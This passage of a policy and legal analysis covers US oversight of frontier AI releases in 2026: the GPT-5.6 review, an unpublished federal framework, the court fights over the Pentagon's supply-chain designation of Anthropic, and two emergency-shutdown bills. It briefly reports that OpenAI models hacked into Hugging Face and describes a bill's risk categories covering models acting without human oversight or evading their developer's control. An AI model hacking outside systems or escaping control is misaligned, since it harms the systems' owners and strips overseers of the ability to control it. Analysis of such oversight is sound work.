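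On July 8, Axios reported in *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9. A White House official disputed the report, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and that any testing or meetings are voluntary. But according to Fortune, OpenAI itself had said that it received a green light from government leadership. Both statements can be literally true, because OpenAI waited for permission that no law required.

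The process had little in common with section 3. The framework did not exist yet, CAISI rather than the NSA did the reported testing, and officials set conditions on the release, a power the order does not give them. OpenAI accepted a short delay while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process", but said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default.

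### Who chooses the first users

Anthropic and OpenAI had each run an early-access program for cybersecurity, Project Glasswing and Daybreak respectively. In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration was taking over the choice of participants, citing two people familiar with the matter (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future rollouts. The White House would reportedly do this through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House again replied that it does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

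If the report is right, the administration went beyond the order in two ways. Under Section 3, developers and officials select partners together, and the order's clearinghouse is for finding flaws and distributing patches, with no role in deciding who gets a model. The report fits what officials did in June, when Lutnick attached a list of permitted users to his letter on Mythos 5. It is weaker evidence of a permanent rule, because Daybreak still existed in September, when its members got the first access to a new OpenAI model.

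A place on the list is valuable, but the order does not define "trusted partner" or set criteria for becoming one. Just Security noted that the law firm A&O Shearman was already advising companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a hypothetical example of abuse in which officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart.

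### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders had expected to read the framework because the order classifies only the benchmark. The official replied that the White House would not "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

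The next day, White House staff went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those present agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reported that they could not scan or photograph the document and that a month later they were essentially working from memory. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare.

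Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. In September a source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Under the order, by contrast, coverage depends on a cyber benchmark, whether or not the model's weights are public.

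The framework's largest gap is that it excludes open models. It reportedly states that nothing in it restricts such models once their developers have released them. It offers review before publication only for closed models, though such review matters most for open ones. Some developers of open models complained to Nolan that customers might prefer closed products that look "government-approved". The framework could never have covered the strongest Chinese open models. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

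During the 30 days, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the rule would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model. That would address a danger most proposals miss, because a model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside has it. But "employees" could equally mean government employees, since the order asks for protection against insider risk when officials have access.

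Officials from several agencies would conduct the review, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. A late review tests something close to the actual product, including its safeguards, but it also comes when a delay would hurt the developer most and major changes are hardest to make.

### GPT-6 Astra and other later models

Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, after the framework was complete, was the larger test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical cyber level, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit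 them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI held Astra back for several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the delay to strengthening and testing protections against cyber misuse and unauthorized actions by the model. OpenAI then gave Astra to a limited set of organizations in the Daybreak program, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The strongest cyber functions remained limited to a small group of trusted testers.

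This looks much like the staged release of GPT-5.6, except that OpenAI presented it as the result of its own safety rules. When a developer restricts a model before officials ask, outsiders can't easily tell whether it delayed the release voluntarily or because it expected a request. Six days after the launch, Axios reported that companies still did not know how to begin a review or who would examine their models.

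### Is this licensing in practice?

The United States did not license GPT-5.6, in the sense of giving official permission for something that would otherwise be unlawful. OpenAI would have broken no law by launching on June 26 as planned, and neither the executive order nor the framework penalises companies for not taking part.

There is also good evidence that the large companies wanted a government role. OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline. One of its executives told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations because no lab should make such decisions alone. Just Security saw self-interest in this, because the leading firms gain the government's endorsement, help write the rules and can keep competitors from becoming trusted partners. If companies joined for these reasons, they did not do so under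 duress.

The argument that the review was compulsory in practice begins with Anthropic, which reportedly refused to delay its release and had to withdraw its models three days after the launch. Officials gave a jailbreak as the reason, so the refusal may not have caused the withdrawal order. But OpenAI had to make its own decision two weeks later, while both Anthropic models were still offline, and Lutnick was one of the officials it was dealing with. The Center for American Progress argued that the export controls are an implicit threat to every future frontier model, which makes the program "voluntary" in name only. The head of the export-control bureau encouraged that view in July when he spoke to Congress of "tools at our disposal".

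The threat of export controls works even if its legal basis is weak, because a developer can rarely get a court to review an export-control decision under the usual standards. A company that expects to win the legal argument could still lose weeks of sales without getting a hearing.

Critics with very different politics found the order unclear or arbitrary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, described it as a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime in which nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that it looked more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

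The critics are largely right about GPT-5.6. OpenAI said publicly that it restricted the launch at the government's request and against its own preference, and it opened the model to everyone only after officials were satisfied. The government had recently shown that it could shut down a competitor within hours. The evidence for a general licensing system is weaker. It consists of one clear case, anonymous reports about partner lists and a document that almost nobody outside the briefings has read. This evidence also concerns only a few American companies with closed models. Developers can release open-weight models without asking the government.

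An ordinary licensing system would at least give applicants published criteria, a deadline and a written answer. OpenAI had none of these in June. The bills to create a statutory approval process would provide some of them, but would also make approval explicitly mandatory.

### What a refused developer could appeal

Suppose officials review a new model for 30 days and then ask the developer to wait another two months. The developer can legally ignore the request and release the model. Because the request has no legal consequences, it is not a final agency action that a court could review. If the developer sued, the White House would first cite its statement that decisions rest "entirely with the companies".

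A developer would have a better chance of challenging the NSA director's designation, because it is a formal determination by a named official. But the designation places no duty on the developer, so a court would probably find that it has no legal consequences either. The developer could argue that designation leads in practice to restrictions on its customers, and some judges consider practical effects. The developer would then have to challenge a classified threshold that it might never have seen, and section 5(c) would prevent it from relying on the order's procedures.

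A developer that complies has no decision to appeal. If it instead releases the model and Commerce responds with an export-control letter, it can challenge the letter, but only by the narrow routes that Anthropic had in June, and courts mostly can't examine such a decision.

Customers would also have struggled to challenge the restriction in court. According to *Constitutional Collision*, by the law firm MBHB, courts hearing disputes over government pressure on social media companies have required a clear causal link between officials' actions and the harm, as well as a substantial risk of future injury. A company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have had to show that officials, not OpenAI, had excluded it. OpenAI's statement that it limited the preview at the government's request would have helped, but the public launch 13 days later would probably have ended the case before a judge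 reached that question.

In practice, OpenAI appealed by talking to two cabinet secretaries. This worked quickly and may well have produced better safeguards. A small developer is unlikely to get such meetings, and companies that the White House did not invite in August did not know what the framework contained.

Outsiders who think officials let a dangerous model through have even less basis for a challenge, since the government denies approving anything. They may also not learn of problems found during testing. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. But according to Axios, the final text that companies saw in August had no process for publicly reporting incidents with unreleased models. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

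## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic in two courts

In March 2026, three months before the export-control letter, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and excluded it from defense work. Such a designation restricts government business but does not forbid a company to release a model, and Anthropic went on selling Claude to the public. Anthropic challenged the designation within days, though it never sued over the export controls, and two federal courts have now ruled, with opposite results. Their decisions are the best evidence so far of how American judges treat actions that officials take against a frontier developer on security grounds.

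### The dispute over military use

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. The Pentagon accepted those limits for two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

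That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

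Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4.

### Two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, because it feared that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to attack. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either statute.

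Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ in other ways, which the two courts' opinions describe:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Reach of the exclusion | Supplies for national security systems | The agency's contracts and subcontracts for covered information technology |
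| Notice to the company beforehand | Not in the statute | Yes, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Status during the lawsuit | Blocked from March 26 | In force |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by 2–1 (September 25) |

The 2018 Act allows challenges under section 4713 in only one court, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on March 9.

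### The California ruling

In California, Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether officials had punished Anthropic for its speech. A company that alleges retaliation must show that the First Amendment protected what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If it shows all three, the government must prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

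The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have led to the designation even if Amodei had never spoken publicly. Lin rejected this, partly because the government's lawyers had written in their own filings that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the real fear, signing the contract would not have prevented the designation.

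The Pentagon gave its entire rationale in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic answered with sworn statements that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model first. The government offered no evidence against these statements and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

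Judges reviewing an agency's decision usually consider only the agency's own record, but Lin went beyond it. She considered Anthropic's technical statements because the record did not explain how the technology worked. She also admitted an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here" about a new contract. The limit on evidence does not apply in the same way to constitutional claims, so a developer that alleges retaliation can present more evidence than one that argues only that a decision was unreasonable.

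Lin accepted that she owed the government deference on national security, but wrote that even with "maximum deference" there was no articulable basis to suspect covert sabotage. She read section 3252 as a law about hidden attacks, not open disagreement over contract terms. Officials had also skipped required steps. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, not by the official negotiating the contract, and Hegseth did not discuss any less intrusive measures in his letters to Congress.

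Judge Lin ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation, that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first, and that the designation was arbitrary and not authorized by the statute. She set it aside, permanently barred officials from carrying it out, and refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. The government had already conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from other companies. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

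### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the other designation. They found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 Act.

Katsas, who wrote the opinion, relied heavily on what Anthropic says about its own product. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and its executives describe giving the model values and a character. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation then under way had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

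Lin had looked at similar incidents and concluded little from them. In 2025, the model had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

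The two courts' technical findings are compatible, because Anthropic could have shaped what a model refuses to do before delivery even if it cannot access the model after deployment. In April, the appeals court told the parties to address whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Lin concentrated on secret interference because the statute before her concerns adversaries who sabotage or "subvert" a system. The 2018 Act covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, which gave Katsas more room to count openly trained refusals as manipulation.

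His reading has a basis in the text, but its limits are hard to see. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could become a supply chain risk if it disagreed with the Pentagon about which requests to refuse. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

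On the First Amendment, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for favoring AI regulation. On due process, the majority found that the Pentagon had done enough by promptly telling Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then letting the company contest them. But Anthropic (2026) wrote in its appeal brief that it received the notice on March 4 and the underlying determination only on March 19. The Pentagon answered Anthropic's request for reconsideration in early June, after the judges had heard argument.

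The majority deferred much more broadly than Lin did. It held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" because weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary and docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court denied Anthropic's petitions, so the exclusion stands.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. The Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic fit the definition, but the word "not" is almost certainly missing, since the majority upheld the designation on the ground that the company fit. At the May hearing, she had said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in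 court arguments* (2026).

### The request for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required. It also pointed to the conflict with Lin's ruling.

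The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Full courts rarely rehear cases, but a split panel and a conflicting decision elsewhere make this one a stronger candidate than most.

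### Choice of statute, delay and interim relief

The statute officials chose also determined the definition of risk, the court and the kind of review. Using two statutes at once gave them a further advantage, because Anthropic needed to win both cases to regain its former position. Its California victory removes the order to every civilian agency and the threat to contractors' private dealings, but the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under section 4713.

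Anthropic got its first relief in California 17 days after it sued, when Lin suspended the designation until she could decide the case. Her final ruling took 171 days. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days, even though it expedited its case. Either wait would be too long for a developer whose model is offline, so the developer would depend on a stay while its case was pending.

The D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic a stay on April 8. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. A developer challenging a halt on release could cite its customers' losses as well as its own, though officials would presumably claim a more immediate danger.

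It is unclear how much of the section 4713 exclusion the Pentagon enforced in the meantime. The Clearinghouse reports that the department canceled contracts and began removing Claude, but government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. The *National Review* opinion piece *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* also cited reports that officials were obeying her injunction and letting employees and contractors use Claude. In early March, the Pentagon had set a 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products, which would have passed about three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

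### Telling a security judgment from a reprisal

Lin had unusually direct evidence of motive because Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in the same post that announced the designation. Future officials can avoid leaving such evidence by saying less in public, so her other evidence is more useful as a guide to later cases.

The order of events mattered a great deal. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael's memo justifying it followed on Monday. Before that memo, the government had no record identifying Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The government's reasons also changed once the case began. On March 17, Michael swore that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the danger of tampered updates.

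Lin also compared the measures with the stated danger. A fear that Anthropic might poison a military model does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor could not buy it for unrelated commercial work. Officials' actions were also inconsistent with that fear. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the same product, the Pentagon planned to keep using it for up to six months, and by April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

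The government can fairly answer some of this by saying that a buyer may badly want a product but refuse to depend on a supplier that limits its use, and may need months to replace a supplier it already relies on. The harder problem is that Anthropic's speech and its contract position had the same content. When Amodei publicly explained why he would not drop the two limits, he was both criticizing the government and refusing its terms, so evidence that officials resented the criticism is also evidence that they objected to the refusal. Katsas treated the refusal as the cause, while Lin pointed to the publicity because the private negotiations had stayed cordial and the threats began only after the dispute reached the press.

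Her account explains more of what officials did, especially the ban on unrelated business, which no contract dispute required. The majority's account better explains the narrower exclusion it reviewed, since a military that cannot get the terms it wants may reasonably stop buying. But the Pentagon could have done so without designating Anthropic, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

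## Two bills for emergency orders: the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

The Commerce Department and the Pentagon acted against Anthropic under laws that Congress had not written for AI models. On July 23, 2026, House members introduced two bills that would give officials an emergency power designed for AI models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Lieu's office wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June.

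Both bills would let an official order a model offline immediately, and the developer would have to challenge the order while it was in force. Neither bill requires approval before release.

### "Imminent catastrophic risk"

Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the company's handling of the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage.

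The definition covers only three kinds of incident. In the first, the model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, beyond what is publicly available. In the second, it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the third, it evades the control of its developer or user.

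The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which is broader than the word "imminent" suggests, because a risk can be present long before any harm is near. If tests showed that a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, the risk would exist on the day of the tests, even if nobody tried to make one for years. A judge might still expect some urgency because Congress chose the word "imminent", but the text of the definition would support officials who acted without it.

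The definition also excludes information that anyone can get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. In June, Anthropic's best technical argument was that rival models could produce the same exploit code as Fable 5. That argument might fail under the FRONTIER Act because the exclusion does not count other AI models as sources. Anthropic could reply that help that several companies sell to the public is "publicly available" anyway, and the bill doesn't settle whether it is.

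### Provisional and final orders

The Secretary would have to start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer would normally get notice first, and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger were too imminent, but would have to explain why in writing and offer the developer a chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

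Every order must name the model, describe the source of the danger with reasonable particularity, set a timeline for compliance and state what would end the order. If a repair could remove the danger, the order must describe it. The Secretary can also restrict particular users, purposes or channels, or allow a release only with specified safeguards. In June, Commerce could have used such a power to block the technique in Amazon's report without withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone.

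To replace a provisional order with a final one, the Secretary must make a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing the danger in question, it must also apply them and attach the results. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and without them this second requirement has no effect. The Secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security, a new position, but can overrule that official.

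Unless it provides otherwise, an order covers later versions of the model and new models trained largely on the model's outputs. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. An unrelated person who downloaded the weights before the order was issued probably isn't acting in concert with the developer, so the order could stop further publication but could not recall copies already downloaded.

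The Secretary must rescind an order once the developer meets the stated criteria or the imminent risk has passed. A developer can apply for rescission at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. Congress receives a copy of every order within three days. The bill requires the Commerce Department to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions, but not provisional orders, so the department could halt a model for weeks without telling the public why.

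Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who willfully violates an order could face ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. If the attorney general sues to enforce a final order, the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the order is invalid.

### A worked timeline

Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order on day 0, and both sides use all the time the bill allows up to the hearing decision. Commerce wins the hearing and issues a final order the same day, and the developer immediately sues.

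| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for Commerce to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Commerce decides the hearing and issues a final order; the developer sues |
| 45 | Date on which the provisional order would have lapsed without a final order |
| 50 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule |
| 130 | The final order lapses unless Commerce renews it on a new finding |
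| 220 | A 90-day renewal lapses unless Commerce renews it again |

A developer can speed this up a little. The department has 30 days from receiving the request to decide, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision if no final order replaces it. A request on day *d* therefore ends the provisional order by day *d* + 37. The order lapses on day 45 anyway, so the request brings the end forward only if it arrives before day 8.

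Commerce has a strong reason to meet its own deadline, because if it misses day 45 it has to let the model back online. If the developer has requested a hearing, Commerce must decide the case before it can issue a final order, and it must issue that order before the provisional order lapses. It can't serve another provisional order on the same facts.

A developer that wants to reach a judge sooner could decline the hearing. Commerce could then issue a final order as early as day 11, and the developer could sue that day. But the Secretary could also wait until the provisional order was about to lapse, and by declining, the developer would give up its best chance to see the evidence. At the hearing, Commerce must hand over everything it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information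 to support a reasonable belief, which is a low bar.

### Forty days without a judge

The FRONTIER Act bars every court from reviewing or pausing a provisional order until there is a final one. After that, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. can hear the case, and its decision can be appealed to the D.C. Circuit. Both courts must move as fast as they can, and the order stays in force while they decide.

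Even a stay would be hard to get. Judges usually grant one if the challenger will probably win and the other circumstances favor it. Under the bill, the judge could stay a final order only after determining that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, which is what the developer must prove to win the whole case. Judge Lin took 171 days to reach a final ruling on the Pentagon's designation. At that pace, a developer that sued on day 40 would win on day 211, during the first renewal.

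The bill has a narrow exception for constitutional claims. It preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the "structure or authority" of the Secretary under the Act, violates the Constitution. On day 1, a developer could argue that making it wait 40 days for the result of a hearing denies it due process. It is much less clear that the developer could argue that the Secretary issued the order to punish it for criticizing the government. Anthropic won with that argument in California, but it concerned what officials did, not the design of the statute. A court might accept that limit because the bill's wording is fairly clear and it would only delay such a claim.

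There is a serious case for the delay. If a model can help someone kill thousands of people, a judge who puts it back online after a hurried reading of technical evidence could do irreversible harm. The hearing gives the department time to produce a record that a judge can review. The bill is also far better for developers than the export-control letter, which had no expiry date and included no facts.

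But the June controls lasted only 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could repeat the episode, from the shutdown to the negotiated promises, before a hearing decision was due and without a judge reviewing the case. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, so a developer that suspects the Secretary's motives would have the same problem Anthropic had with an appeal to the under secretary who ran the export-control bureau.

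A better compromise would let the developer ask a judge for relief within the first week, while the order stayed in force. The public would lose little protection, because a judge who saw a plausible danger would refuse. If the judge saw that the order was a pretext, he or she could end it before the developer had lost six weeks of sales.

### Private assessors and the 72-hour referral

Commerce would need a way to learn that a model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the under secretary for AI security. This would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company's safety rules and safeguards are adequate, including for models that only its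 own staff use.

The bill treats safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether they do. One might count faster drug discovery as a large benefit, while the other might think no such benefit justifies a small chance of a pandemic.

An assessor that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion. The bill sets no deadline for reaching it. After a referral, the Secretary must consider an emergency order but need not issue one.

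An assessor paid by the developer is at obvious risk of capture, so the bill includes several safeguards. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. Assessors must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the findings first. The under secretary can order another assessment to check the results. Each year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report on whether the assessors are independent in practice.

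The strongest safeguard is probably the rule on when an assessor loses its licence. The under secretary must revoke the licence if models the assessor verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient repair that the developer failed to make. This gives an assessor that is unsure a reason to report the problem. An assessor can also lose its licence for failing to make a referral.

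The weaknesses arise mostly because the developer chooses and pays its assessor. Large developers must also hire an auditor to check whether they follow their own safety rules, and the bill forbids them to tie that auditor's pay to the result. It has no such ban for the more important assessors and leaves their conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary. It also doesn't require developers to change assessors periodically. Victims of a disaster could sue an assessor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

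The bill also does not clearly require a developer to make the repairs its assessor recommends. The company must describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor must give an opinion on whether that is enough. If it isn't, the government finds out, and the public may read a redacted version of the original report. But unless the new regulations add a duty to repair, officials would have no ordinary power to order repairs to a model that is inadequately protected but poses no imminent risk of catastrophe.

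If the Secretary ignores a referral, the bill gives nobody the right to demand an order. The required reports to Congress cover orders the Secretary issued, but not referrals the Secretary turned down. However, state attorneys general can sign up to receive the referrals. The bill wouldn't let them halt the model, but a Secretary who protected a favored company would have to expect that state officials knew of the warning.

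The under secretary has 180 days to write the rules for licensing assessors, and developers then have up to a year to comply after the first assessor with capacity gets its licence. The bill sets no such delay for the emergency power in section 8, so the Secretary might use it for well over a year without any assessor's reports.

### The exclusivity clause and the June export order

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier developer from working on or releasing a model because the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This would apply even if the risk were only a substantial part of the official's reason. Officials could not rely on any other law unless that law expressly refers to section 8. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately in the district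 court in Washington.

The June letter plainly restricted the release of two models, so the dispute would be about the reason. Lutnick cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military-intelligence services. He did not cite a risk that they would kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion in property. Commerce would therefore argue that it had controlled an export, as it does with advanced chips, and that section 8 did not apply.

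Anthropic could have made a good case in reply that the government's real concern was what the model could do in anyone's hands. Officials had first demanded a fix for the jailbreak, and David Sacks described it as enabling a cyber weapon. But to use the exclusivity clause, Anthropic would have had to show that officials acted because they feared a catastrophe, while maintaining its public position that the jailbreak was minor. These positions are consistent, since the clause depends on the government's reasons for acting, but they are awkward to argue together.

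The clause would probably not have stopped a carefully written letter, because it restrains officials only when they claim the gravest danger. They could still use other laws, and avoid the hearing, the burden of proof and the 45-day limit, by describing a cyber risk as serious but not catastrophic, or as a matter of foreign intelligence.

Being able to sue would still have helped Anthropic a great deal. Export-control law exempts licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review, but the FRONTIER Act gives the district court jurisdiction over claims under the exclusivity clause "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A judge could have asked Commerce why it really acted. The answer would matter less if the clause covered any restriction that officials impose because of a model's capabilities.

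All of this assumes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have counted as frontier models in the first place.

### The 10^26 threshold

The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting those used in any later fine-tuning. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

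The emergency power does not cover a model below the threshold, however dangerous the model is. The exclusivity clause does not protect the developer of such a model either, so officials who wanted to stop it would have to return to export controls or another law written for a different purpose.

The bill lets the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. It also instructs the under secretary to set the threshold where it best captures the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency. These provisions conflict because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 5 × 10^25 in two years. The model would then fall below the threshold, and officials could not lower the threshold to cover it, even if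 they could see that it was as dangerous as before.

Developers could also keep a model below the computing threshold by training it on material written by a larger one. The definition counts computing used for training and modification but doesn't mention computing used to produce the training data. Officials might not know which models are covered, because the statement that large developers must file with Commerce lists their names, addresses, owners and contacts but not how much computing they use.

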